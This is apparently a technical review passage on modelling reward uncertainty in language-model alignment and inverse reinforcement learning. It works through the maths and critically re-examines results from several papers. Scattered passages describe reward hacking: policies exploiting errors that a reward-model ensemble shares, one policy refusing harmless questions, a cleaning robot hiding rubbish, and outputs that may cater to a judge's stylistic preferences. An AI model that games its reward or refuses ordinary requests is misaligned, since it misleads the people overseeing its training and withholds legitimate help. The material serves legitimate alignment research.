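The covariance matrix Σ records these relationships, with the variance of each reward on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of rewards in its other entries. Ensembles and Bayesian linear heads can supply the covariances because each possible reward function scores every action.

For a language model, let π be the list of probabilities that a policy gives to the possible responses, and r the list of their rewards. The expected reward is πᵀr, and its variance is πᵀΣπ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of r. For a robot, the expected number of visits to each state and action replaces the probabilities.

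An engineer who fine-tunes a reference policy π₀ mainly wants to know whether the new policy π is better. With d = π − π₀, the improvement is dᵀr and its variance is dᵀΣd. The entries of d sum to zero, so an error that raises every score equally has no effect on the improvement.

Suppose the reference policy chooses two responses equally often, and the new policy chooses them 80% and 20% of the time. Both rewards have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.9. The new policy's expected reward has a standard deviation of 0.98, but its improvement over the reference policy has a standard deviation of only 0.13. Ignoring the covariance would raise that standard deviation to 0.42.

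In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan scored RewardBench responses with ten reward heads on one base model. Their results suggest that much of a real reward model's error is shared across responses. On reasoning prompts, the variance across heads averaged 4.71 for the preferred response but only 0.09 for the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. If the errors on the two responses had been independent and equally large, the gap variance would have been about 9.4. On chat prompts, the figures were 4.22 and 2.37. Some of the shared error probably comes from the heads' arbitrary zero points.

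### The probability of doing worse than the reference

Banerjee and colleagues assume that the estimated rewards R equal the true rewards r* plus Gaussian errors with covariance Σ. They define risk as the probability that the trained policy's true expected reward is no higher than the reference policy's. The policy maximises its estimated reward while staying close to the reference:

maximise Rᵀπ subject to ½ dᵀHd ≤ ε

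The matrix H determines which changes count as large. If H is the identity matrix, a given change in probability counts equally for every response. For small changes, a KL penalty behaves like an H that gives more weight to changes in the probabilities of rare responses. Setting H = Σ gives more weight to changes that would make the improvement more uncertain.

If ε is small enough that no probability reaches zero, the solution for one prompt is

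d ∝ H⁻¹(R − c)

where the constant c makes the changes sum to zero. The true improvement is r*ᵀd, which is a positive multiple of Rᵀv. Here v is the change that the same method would make if it knew the true rewards. Since R is Gaussian, so is Rᵀv, with mean r*ᵀv and variance vᵀΣv. This gives

risk = Φ(−r*ᵀv / √(vᵀΣv))

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, H = Σ maximizes the ratio inside Φ, so no other choice of H has a lower risk. The limit ε doesn't appear in the formula, so for small changes, keeping the policy closer to the reference reduces how much worse it can get but not the probability that it gets worse.

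Suppose three equally likely responses have true rewards of 1, 1.5 and 2, and their estimates have independent errors with standard deviations of 3, 0.3 and 0.3. With H equal to the identity, the ratio is 0.33 and the risk is 37%, because a large positive error in the worst response's estimate can easily dominate the update. With H = Σ, the update shifts probability almost entirely between the two responses with reliable estimates, which raises the ratio to 1.20 and lowers the risk to 11%.

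The same effect was larger in the three-action simulation where the risk fell from 39% to 0.15%. If both figures follow the formula, the ratio rose from 0.28 to about 3. The 0.15% can't come from simply counting draws, since 0.15% of 1,000 draws is 1.5.

This method keeps the probabilities of uncertain responses near their reference values, whether their scores are high or low. A variance penalty instead makes an uncertain response less likely even if its score is average.

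Banerjee and colleagues proposed another version in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, which multiplies the KL penalty for each response by its variance. They give the optimal policy as

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(R(x, y) / βσ²(x, y))

This formula can't be exactly right, because adding a constant to every reward changes its policy but not the optimisation problem. If two responses both score 2 and have variances of 1 and 4, the formula favours the more certain one. Subtracting 3 from both scores reverses this. The exact solution subtracts a constant from R before dividing by the variance, with the constant chosen so that the probabilities sum to one.

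### Simulations with known variances

In simulations with 50 to 1,000 possible responses and known variances, Banerjee and colleagues found a risk of 5–7% with the covariance-weighted constraint and 16–19% with the unweighted one. With a variance penalty, the risk was 17–20% at λ = 0.1 and 20–33% at λ = 1.

The poor result for the penalty fits the earlier calculation, in which a penalty of σ²/2β cancels the inflation caused by noise. That inflation comes from the exponential in the optimal policy and matters when the policy moves far from the reference. For small moves, the probabilities change almost in proportion to the scores, so unbiased errors average out and a penalty with a fixed λ only adds a bias.

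The advantage of covariance weighting depends on large differences between the variances and on good estimates of them, and it disappears if the variances are all equal. In another set of simulations, the unweighted constraint had a risk of 3.4%, and the weighted one had a risk of 0.8% with the exact variances. Estimating the variances from five ensemble members raised the weighted constraint's risk to 2.3%, and estimating them from three raised it to 5.2%, higher than that of the unweighted constraint.

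### Applying the method to language models

The theorem doesn't cover training a real language model, because the probability of a long response is so small that almost any useful change would break the condition on ε. Banerjee and colleagues therefore tested their approach first on choosing among 16 candidate responses to each of 512 prompts. They used a 20-head reward model to estimate the rewards and variances, and a separate reward model trained on human preferences as the gold reward.

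With equally likely candidates, the unweighted update did worse than the reference in 29.2% of cases, the covariance-weighted update in 23.5%, and a variance penalty with λ = 0.1 in 31.0%. The gain from covariance weighting is smaller than in the simulations. The estimate of Σ contained only variances, so it ignored errors that the candidates shared.

For full training, they developed Risk-Aware Policy Optimization (RAPO), which replaces each reward with (R − c)/σ² and keeps the ordinary KL penalty. They compared it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, with either the raw score or a variance-penalised score as PPO's reward. The table gives the percentage of trained policies whose average gold reward on 128 prompts was no higher than the reference policy's. Each column is for a different upper limit on the KL divergence from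 the reference policy.

| Model and reward | KL up to 0.5 | KL up to 2 | KL up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, raw score | 15.5 | 20.2 | 37.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B, variance penalty | 15.7 | 20.3 | 37.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B, RAPO | 14.8 | 18.7 | 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, raw score | 27.7 | 47.2 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, variance penalty | 26.7 | 46.2 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RAPO | 7.0 | 5.8 | 4.7 |

RAPO has a large advantage on the larger model, but it is unclear how many policies this result is based on. The text reports about 20 Qwen policies per method, while a table reports 60 to 69. With either number, the difference at the looser limits is too large to be chance. However, these limits are only maximums, so RAPO's policies may also have stayed closer to the reference. The table doesn't show how much caution reduced average gold reward.

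The variance penalty used λ = 0.1 because that value had worked best in an earlier study with different reward models. Comparisons don't determine the unit of reward, so the same λ could be far too small here, which would explain why the penalty made almost no difference.

RAPO also departs from the theory in how it centres the scores. PPO drew one response per prompt, so the constant c had to come from a batch of different prompts. In a repeat of the Qwen experiment with five reward heads, RAPO's failure rate rose to between 14% and 22%. The failure rate with raw scores also rose, to between 48% and 74%. That method doesn't use the variance, so something besides the quality of the variance estimate must have changed.

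In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 ordinary and 80 variance-aware policies for each combination of language model and reward model to measure how much results varied between runs. The variance-aware policies had more consistent average rewards. For most combinations, a prompted language model gave each response a score range from a to b, and the researchers used (b − a)²/12 as the variance and the midpoint as the true reward. For a range 10 points wide, the variance is 8.3, which makes the KL penalty 8.3 times as heavy as in ordinary training. A heavier penalty would make the results more consistent even if the variances were unrelated to errors in the scores.

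### Rewards inferred from behaviour

In control, research on reward uncertainty began with demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir introduced Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in 2007. Their method starts with a probability distribution over reward functions and updates it using the demonstrator's choices. The usual assumption is that the demonstrator picks an action a in state s with probability

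P(a | s) ∝ exp(b Q(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards, and b measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the best action. With two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with b times the Q-values in place of the scores. Reward functions that make the observed choices likely gain probability.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) applied similar reasoning to rewards written by engineers in *Inverse Reward Design*. They treated the written reward as evidence about what the engineer wanted in the training environments, not as a complete statement of the goal. In their main example, an engineer writes a reward for the terrain they had in mind, such as grass and dirt, and the robot later encounters lava. The written reward is consistent with many possible rewards for lava. The robot samples several complete reward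 functions and chooses the path whose lowest return across those samples is highest.

Suppose that each step has a reward of −1 and that three sampled reward functions give a square of lava a value of 1, 0 and −4. A short path takes five steps and crosses three lava squares, while a detour avoids the lava but takes nine steps. The short path has an average return of −8, against −9 for the detour, but its worst case is −17. A planner that uses the average crosses the lava, and a cautious one takes the detour. Each sampled function gives all three lava squares the same value, so the calculation includes their shared error, which a separate variance for each square would leave out. The test environments were designed to contain lava.

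### An unknown tile in a gridworld

Early Bayesian methods were slow because they had to solve the planning problem again for each candidate reward function. AVRIL, a faster method from 2021, trains a network to output a mean and a variance for each reward, as a Gaussian reward model does. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) argues that AVRIL understates the uncertainty because it ties the rewards to a single set of Q-values.

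Their own method, QVIRL, learns a Gaussian distribution over the Q-values, including their covariances. A network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a list of features for each state and action, and pairs with similar features get a high correlation. The rewards then follow from the relation

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the best action in the next state)

On 100 random 8-by-8 gridworlds with five short demonstrations each, QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states, and AVRIL's did so in 52%. AVRIL was also very sensitive to the weight of the term that links rewards to Q-values. In a smaller gridworld, raising this weight from 0.2 to 0.5 shrank the standard deviation almost to zero in eight of nine states.

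An example shows how QVIRL's uncertainty changes a decision. The reward of every tile but one is almost exactly known. Before any demonstrations, the remaining tile's reward has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. An agent in the bottom-right corner can reach the goal quickly by crossing this tile or take a longer route around it. QVIRL learns from one demonstration, which is consistent with either route being best.

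Planning with the mean rewards gives a Q-value of 8.0 for crossing the tile and 5.2 for going round, so the agent crosses. When Bajgar and colleagues replace each reward with its mean minus two standard deviations, the value of crossing falls to 2.7 and the agent goes round. With the original standard deviation of 10, the value would have fallen by about 16 instead of 5.3, so the demonstration must have reduced the standard deviation to roughly 3. The researchers chose which tile would be unknown, and the example doesn't test whether avoiding it is worthwhile.

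The random gridworlds are a better test because nobody placed the uncertain regions by hand. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 states, which left the rest uncertain. For each method, the researchers trained one policy to maximise the average return and another to maximise CVaR, here the average return under the worst tenth of possible reward functions. They used ValueWalk, a slower sampling method, as the reference for the correct distribution. The last two columns show how every policy scores under ValueWalk's distribution. Scores are scaled so that 0 is a random policy and 100 is the best policy for the true reward.

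| Method and objective | True return | Average over possible rewards | Worst tenth of possible rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

With ValueWalk's distribution, caution did not measurably reduce true return. With QVIRL's, it reduced true return by about 4 points and barely improved the worst tenth. A distribution can therefore have well-calibrated intervals for individual rewards and still do little to help a whole policy avoid bad outcomes. AVRIL gained 59 points from caution despite having the worst uncertainty estimates. Its mean policy was worse than random and had a lot of room to improve, so the gain is little evidence of the quality of its variance.

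### Learning variance from a risk-averse demonstrator

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the demonstrator cares only about average reward. The choices of a demonstrator who avoids risk also depend on how much the rewards vary, so they reveal more about the rewards. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this extra information to learn a distribution for each reward. The variance of each distribution describes randomness in the reward itself.

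The method compares the whole distribution of the demonstrator's returns with that of the learned policy. For a return z, let F_E(z) and F_π(z) be the probabilities that the demonstrator and the policy get z or less. Training adjusts the rewards to reduce

∫ max(F_E(z) − F_π(z), 0) dz

which is zero when the demonstrator is at least as likely as the policy to exceed every possible return. Suppose the demonstrator always gets 1, while the policy gets 0 or 2 on a coin flip. Their averages are equal, so a method that matches averages finds nothing to correct. The integral is 0.5, because the policy has a 50% chance of exceeding any value between 1 and 2 and the demonstrator has none. The policy, in turn, maximises CVaR, usually for the worst 5% of returns.

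In a 5-by-5 gridworld, Wu and colleagues placed one reliable goal and one whose reward had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. They trained a risk-averse agent and recorded ten runs, and the agent went to the reliable goal in nine of them. Their method found both goals and assigned a high variance to the unreliable one. A Bayesian method that matched only average returns missed the variance and wrongly inferred a high reward in one corner.

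The demonstrations alone don't prove that the avoided goal has a variable reward. A Gaussian reward with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 has a 5% CVaR of −1.06, so an agent with this objective would be equally reluctant to pursue a goal that always gives a reward of −1.06. Telling the two cases apart depends on assumptions about the agent's attitude to risk and about likely rewards. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds a reward distribution compatible with the behaviour, not a uniquely correct one.

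They also tried it on recordings of freely moving mice, for which they had measurements of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. The average inferred rewards had a correlation of about 0.3 with average dopamine levels. A skewed distribution matched the dopamine data better than a Gaussian.

The robot control experiments added risks to three simulated tasks. In the running task, a robot that exceeds a speed limit has a 10% chance at each step of losing 70 points. The other two tasks penalise a robot for leaning too far. Given ten demonstrations by a risk-averse agent, the method earned 3,469 points on the running task, compared with 3,540 for the demonstrator and 2,828 for a policy that copied the demonstrated actions. On a hopping task, the method earned 886 points, compared with 892 for the demonstrator and 346 for the copying policy.

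These scores don't measure how much average return the method loses by being cautious, because the comparison doesn't include a version that maximises average return. On the running task without random penalties, the method scored 7,779 and a competing method scored 11,231, mainly because the method had less data. With as much data as its competitor, it scored 11,239.

### Rarely compared behaviour

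The quality of some behaviour can also be uncertain because people have compared it with alternatives only a few times. *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) first models each trajectory's chance of beating an average one with a Beta distribution, which narrows as the number of judgements grows. Three wins and one loss give an estimated 75% chance of winning, with a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points. With 300 wins and 100 losses, the estimate is the same but the standard deviation falls to about 2 points.

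A second network then predicts a Gaussian reward for each step. Training draws rewards from these Gaussians, adjusts their total using the comparisons and the Beta distribution, and penalises the squared distance between the original and adjusted totals. Xu and colleagues prove that repeated adjustment reaches the same total from any starting point. But once the target is fixed, this loss has the same form as the one that drove the variances towards zero in Lou and colleagues' reward model. Any remaining spread may depend on stopping the adjustment early or on the network's dropout, so it isn't clear that the final variance reflects the number of comparisons.

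The policy learns a distribution of returns from these rewards and maximises CVaR. The method draws a new reward error at each step, so errors partly cancel over many steps. Independent draws suit noisy rewards but understate the effect of a shared error caused by too few comparisons.

The researchers created the uncertain regions by adding noise to the robot's movements in certain areas, which made trajectories there more varied and each one rarer in the comparisons. The same noise was present during evaluation, so the areas with little data were also the dangerous ones. The simulated preference labels depended on time spent in the risky areas as well as the true reward, which could lower even the predicted means there.

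Experiments on two robot tasks compared the full method with a version that maximised the average return. The table shows averages over four training runs, each evaluated on 100 episodes.

| Task and objective | Average return | Worst tenth of episodes | Steps in the risky area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, average return | −1,768 | −2,635 | 53 |
| Ant, CVaR | −1,896 | −2,215 | 22 |
| Swimmer, average return | −2,575 | −4,070 | 231 |
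| Swimmer, CVaR | −2,913 | −3,498 | 114 |

Caution lowered the average return by about 7% for the ant and 13% for the swimmer. It improved results in the worst tenth of episodes by 16% and 14% and roughly halved the time spent in the risky area. Replacing the learned Beta distribution with a uniform one hurt results in the worst tenth on both tasks, so the comparison counts seem to help even if the final variance doesn't represent them well.

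In three simpler mazes, the full method had a slightly higher average return than ordinary preference learning and a much better worst tenth. In the first maze, its average was 32.6, compared with 30.8 for ordinary preference learning, and its worst tenth was −16.6, compared with −60. The full method's worst-tenth result varied widely across runs, with a standard deviation of 59.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

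In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) measures uncertainty by both the disagreement between several networks that estimate Q-values and the variance of annotators' ratings for each state and action. A filter gives a reward less weight when either measure is high. Because a Q-value covers the whole future return, disagreement between the networks can reflect errors that accumulate over many steps.

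Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents than nine other methods across gridworlds and simulated robot tasks. Singha describes performance as competitive on tasks whose reward was correct to begin with, which suggests that caution reduced performance only slightly there, but this description doesn't quantify the loss. The annotators were simulated, so the design of the test determined where they disagreed.

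The method also assumes that the reward's expected error has an upper limit that rises with the two uncertainty measures. One of Singha's examples shows how this could fail. A cleaning robot rewarded for visible cleanliness might hide the rubbish instead of removing it. If annotators see only the tidy room, they will all rate it highly. With enough training on those ratings, the networks will also predict similar values, so the filter will not discount the reward.

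## Results from training language and image models

A cautious reward can improve a policy even if its predicted variance contains no information about uncertainty. The model that predicts the variance may also have a more accurate mean, or the penalty may just make the policy change more slowly, so that training ends before much reward hacking occurs. For example, suppose a model's variance equals its mean for every response. With λ = 0.5, the effective reward is μ − 0.5μ = 0.5μ. Halving every reward gives the same optimal policy as doubling the KL coefficient, so an engineer could have achieved the same result without predicting a variance.

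Three comparisons would separate these explanations. Training on the same means without a penalty shows what the mean contributes. Shuffling the variances between responses keeps the size of the penalty but removes the information about which responses are uncertain. Comparing policies at the same KL divergence, instead of the same training step, shows whether they differ only because one has moved less. None of the studies below ran all three comparisons, but several ran a close version of one.

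### Ensembles and the errors they share

Coste and colleagues introduced the mean, lowest-score and variance-weighted rules for ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They used between three and ten reward models and, according to Hahami and colleagues, found that the two pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning, but found that hacking did not go away, because every model in the ensemble gave high scores to some of the same bad responses and the policy could still exploit them.

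Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what disagreement can reveal. Suppose each model's error has a part that all the models share, with variance C, and an independent part, with variance U. For J models,

error variance of the average score = C + U/J

expected disagreement = U(J − 1)/J

where disagreement is the average squared distance from the ensemble's mean. The table applies these formulas to five models whose errors each have a total variance of 1.

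| Correlation between the models' errors | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

As the ensemble members' errors become more alike, their average becomes less reliable and they disagree less. A variance penalty therefore subtracts less, even though a larger penalty is needed.

Choosing the highest-scoring response makes the remaining error matter more. Afrin and Shihab prove that if the errors have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the highest-scoring of K responses is overrated by at most √(2v log K) on average, excluding any constant offset for the prompt. For Gaussian errors, v is the variance of the error in the models' average score. If each model's error has a variance of 1, the limit with 64 responses is 2.88 for a single model and 2.23 for five models whose errors have a correlation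 of 0.5. An unlimited number of such models would lower it only to 2.04.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that an error shared by every model in an ensemble can't be detected from the scores alone. If a response's true quality were higher by some amount and every model's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would stay the same. Detecting the error requires an outside measure of quality, such as a gold reward, but independent noise in that measure looks exactly like a shared error. They recommend using two measures that work differently, such as an exact answer checker and a separate judge, because the measures' independent errors cancel out of the covariance between the two sets of error estimates. Most of the results in this section depend on a single automated judge at a time.

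### Low quantiles and filters

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a risk-averse score on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a language model. Their training data mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose a harmful answer is worth 3 to annotators judging helpfulness and −1 to those judging harmlessness, while a refusal is worth 0.5 to nearly everyone. The harmful answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, so ranking by the mean selects it. Its 10% quantile under a Gaussian is −1.56, well below the refusal's.

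Scoring responses by a low quantile made the reward models less likely to favour the harmful response. The variance came from a conflict between two objectives, so the result doesn't depend on detecting missing data. However, the test compared scores for existing responses. A policy trained on those scores might have found harmful responses that both groups of annotators would have overlooked.

Dorka (2024) learned reward quantiles directly by quantile regression, instead of computing them from a Gaussian's μ and σ, and then trained policies on the lower ones. To learn the 10% quantile, quantile regression adds 0.1 to the loss for each unit by which a target exceeds the prediction and 0.9 for each unit by which it falls short. The total loss is lowest when a tenth of the targets lie below the prediction. The method works for distributions with several peaks. In the earlier example, half the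 raters gave response P a 2 and the other half gave it a −2, so its 10% quantile is −2. The Gaussian formula gives −2.56, which is lower than any rating.

Lou and colleagues used uncertainty to filter responses as well as to penalise them. A filter doesn't change the scores of the remaining responses, so it can't distort their order, but its results depend heavily on the chosen limit. With a limit of 1 on the standard deviation, a response with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.9 keeps its full score, while one with a standard deviation of 1.1 is removed.

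### PURM and a 3-billion-parameter policy

Sun and colleagues ran one of the most direct tests of a learned variance in policy training. They used PPO to train the language model Qwen2.5-3B on prompts from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. The reward models had 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o wrote a reference answer to each test prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the policy's answer was better, with the two answers in random order. The table gives each policy's highest win rate and the training step at which the policy reached it. Before training, the win rate was 14.6%.

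| Reward | Step of the peak | Peak win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 640 | 49.1 |
| Five models, mean | 896 | 47.0 |
| Five models, lowest score | 896 | 50.3 |
| Five models, mean minus half the variance | 896 | 47.8 |
| BRME (several heads, each with a variance) | 832 | 40.7 |
| RRM (extra training data to remove biases) | 576 | 49.2 |
| PURM | 960 | 54.7 |

The ensembles peaked 256 steps later than Bradley–Terry, but two of the three had a lower peak. Since the plain average also peaked at step 896, the delay didn't come from penalising disagreement. Subtracting half the variance added only 0.8 points to the average's peak. These results are close to null for ensemble pessimism, although the lowest-score rule beat the average by 3.3 points.

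PURM's advantage of 5.6 points over Bradley–Terry is larger. Its later peak is less impressive than it looks. Every peak in the table falls on a multiple of 64 steps, so if Sun and colleagues tested the policies every 64 steps, PURM peaked just one test after the ensembles. Training steps also don't show how far each policy had moved from its starting point. The main results show one curve per method, without error bars. Each peak is also the best of many tests on the same prompts, and picking the best result favours methods whose results fluctuate.

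The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is another reason for caution. A win rate of 54.7% means that a 3-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o more often than not. The model may have learned to produce traits that the judge rates highly, such as a particular length or style, as well as better answers. But Sun and colleagues show two harmless questions that the Bradley–Terry policy refused to answer and the PURM policy answered normally. Excessive refusal is a recognisable form of reward hacking, though two examples don't establish how common it was.

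### What PURM's penalty does

PURM's effective reward is μ − λu, where u is the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of other responses. The runs above used λ = 10. Setting λ = 0 keeps the same mean but removes the penalty. PURM then performed about as well as Bradley–Terry, which suggests that the improvement came from the penalty. With λ = 50, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

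Subtracting λσ from the mean and rewarding the policy with a random draw from the predicted Gaussian both did worse than the overlap penalty. A random draw equals the mean on average, so it adds noise without making the policy more cautious. The poor result for σ is hard to interpret because u can't exceed 1, while σ has no upper limit. If both penalties used λ = 10, the σ penalty may have been too large. Testing several values of λ for σ would settle this.

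The overlap penalty is also an odd kind of caution, because it can favor a response with a below-average mean over a typical one. In the earlier example, where every other response had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a typical response had an overlap of 1.00 and one with a mean of 3 had an overlap of 0.32. With λ = 10, their effective rewards are −10 and −0.2, so the penalty widens the gap between them from 3 to 9.8. A response with a mean of −3 also has an overlap of 0.32, so its effective reward is −6.2, higher than the typical response's.

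This reversal disappears if the other responses vary more. If their means have a standard deviation of 3, the typical response gets −5.5, the one at 3 gets −0.9 and the one at −3 gets −6.9. But the penalty still widens the gap between the typical response and the one at 3, from 3 to 4.6. PURM therefore seems to have reshaped the reward in favour of responses that stand out, rather than shrinking the rewards or slowing the policy down.

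The predicted σ still has some influence. For a response with a mean of 6 in the first example, raising σ from 1 to 3 raises the penalty from 0.1 to 3.1, so an extreme score loses more when it is uncertain. One could test whether this matters by computing the overlap with the same σ for every response. If the win rate stayed near 54.7%, the gain would come from reshaping the means, not from the learned variance.

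Sun and colleagues compared each new response with a list of up to a million earlier ones. Over 960 steps, the list would lose its oldest entries only if training scored more than about 1,040 responses per step. The early, ordinary responses therefore probably stayed in the list, which makes it less likely that the penalty simply tracked the policy's recent responses, though later policies would still have supplied a growing share of the list.

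### Anchored and plain Gaussian models in training

Fang and colleagues tested their Gaussian reward models on a smaller policy, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The reward models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on the MultiPref dataset. UltraRM-13b, an open reward model with 13 billion parameters, supplied the gold reward. The researchers trained the policy with PPO for one pass through 20,000 prompts, with a KL coefficient of 0.02, and tested it on 500 other prompts. For best-of-n selection, they generated 64 responses to each test prompt and used each reward model to choose among the first n, with n ranging from 1 to 64.

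In best-of-n selection, Bradley–Terry with vote shares, Bradley–Terry with majority labels and the plain Gaussian model performed similarly. The model with anchors, which are extra labels for low and high quality, performed best, especially when the anchors came from the Skywork reward model. In PPO, the model with anchors stayed stable and kept a high gold score, while the gold scores of Bradley–Terry with majority labels and the plain Gaussian model quickly fell.

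The plain Gaussian model was less stable than the Bradley–Terry model trained on the same vote shares, so adding a variance output didn't protect the policy and may have made it less robust. Li and colleagues, who train reward models for images, saw a more extreme failure in the reward model itself. With only the Thurstone loss, their model ranked 52.0% of pairs correctly, barely better than chance. Adding their penalty terms raised this to 73.5%.

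The size of the rewards may explain the failures in PPO. Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the scores, and the three models without anchors performed about equally under it. In PPO, larger scores act like a smaller KL coefficient. Fang and colleagues found that majority labels produce larger score gaps than vote shares do, so the majority-label policy was probably under more pressure to move away from the reference policy. The plain Gaussian model's scores have an arbitrary scale, which may also have been large. Rescaling each model's scores to have the same spread on the reference policy's responses would test this explanation.

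Fang and colleagues use the Gaussian quantile at a chosen level q for best-of-n selection but do not state whether the PPO reward was this quantile or the mean. If it was the mean, the anchored model's stability came from better means or a better scale, since the variance was not part of the reward. The model's anchor labels came from strong judges, which could have improved the means directly.

The selection results provide better evidence about the variance. Within the anchored model, lower quantiles selected responses with higher gold scores. The quantile at q = 50% is the mean, and lowering q changes only how much of σ is subtracted from it, while the means and candidate responses stay the same. Slower training can't explain the improvement because selection involves no training. The comparison therefore shows that σ contains information useful for choosing responses.

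That information might be about quality instead of uncertainty. For example, if long, rambling answers have a large σ and UltraRM gives them low scores, subtracting σ would improve selection in the same way as a length penalty. The Bayesian adjustment described earlier moves noisier scores closer to the average, which could help distinguish the two explanations. In the earlier example, scores of 2 and −2 implied expected true values of 1 and −1. Tripling the noise variance would make them 0.5 and −0.5. If σ measures noise in the scores, then as σ increases, the gold score should fall among high-scoring responses and rise among low-scoring ones. If σ is another sign of poor quality, the gold score should fall in both groups.

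### Better rewards without a penalty

Duan and colleagues ran a comparison in which only the rewards changed. Their Bayesian reward model treats its features and weights as random, but they do not mention penalizing the resulting spread in rewards when they describe PPO training. They used an 8-billion-parameter version of the model to train two 8-billion-parameter policies on 20,000 instructions, then tested the policies on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following.

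The average score of the first policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rose from 67.5% to 75.0%. Nearly all of the gain came from two benchmarks: TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, where the score rose from 32.6% to 72.0%, and RACE, a reading test, where it rose from 66.5% to 83.3%. The average on the other six rose from 73.5% to 74.1%. A short run of PPO can hardly have taught the policy that many facts, so it may have learned to give answers in a form that could be scored.

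The second policy barely changed, from 62.1% to 62.3%, and a baseline called PoE did better, at 63.9%. (These averages come from the individual benchmark scores, which the published averages for the baselines don't match.)

With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the first policy beat its pre-PPO version on 50% of a set of difficult user questions, lost on 22% and tied on the rest. Two human experts compared 50 pairs, and on average the policy won 51% and lost 31%. The human judgements make this result more convincing than a gold reward alone would. However, the policy was compared only with its pre-PPO version, so an ordinary reward model might have produced a similar improvement.

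Duan and colleagues also ran a best-of-n test in which the Bradley–Terry model's selections showed reward hacking as the KL divergence grew, while their own model remained consistent with the gold reward. A reward model can resist hacking to some extent through its scores alone. Evidence that a variance penalty works should therefore include a comparison with the same reward model without the penalty.

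### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, also make a policy cautious without a predicted variance, by penalising unusual responses. They train a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the policy. The penalty is the network's squared error, which should be small for responses like those it was trained on and larger for unusual ones.

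The experiment used best-of-n selection, with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generating the responses and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project scoring them. The small network was trained only on responses to training questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 has harder mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The experiment measured quality by whether the final answer was correct, which is more reliable than a learned gold reward. Each cell gives the accuracy at the best number of responses, then the accuracy with 512.

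| Test | Reward only (%) | Penalty only (%) | Reward and penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

The penalty greatly reduced the harm from selecting among many responses. On GSM8K, combining the reward model with the penalty worked best, so both contributed. On the other two tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response worked best. The penalty can't have worked there by making the reward more reliable, because adding the reward made the results worse.

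Two examples from Yu and colleagues suggest that familiarity is related to a response's length, correctness or format. In one, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000 responses to the same question, even though the solution broke the instruction to put the final answer after a special marker. With the penalty, it fell to 996th. In the other, a short, correct solution in the required format rose from 976th to first.

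The 1.7% accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard also suggests a formatting problem. Many of the benchmark's questions have only a few possible answers, so guessing would score higher, and many of the selected responses probably contained no answer in a format that could be scored. A sensible control would be to choose at random among the responses with correctly formatted answers. Another would be to take a majority vote over the answers, since the most typical response will often contain the most common answer.

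Yu and colleagues also tried predicting the features of a random network instead of the reward model's. With 512 responses on GSM8K and a penalty weight of 0.8, accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's features, so it isn't enough to penalise responses whose features are hard to predict. More accurate predictions didn't help either. Networks with about half the prediction error gave final accuracies of 78% to 80%, while the simpler ones gave 81% to 82%, apparently because the more accurate networks could also reproduce the features of unusual responses.

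These results come from selecting among responses sampled from a fixed policy. A policy trained against the penalty could learn to produce bad responses with familiar features, which would rarely appear among 512 samples from a fixed policy.

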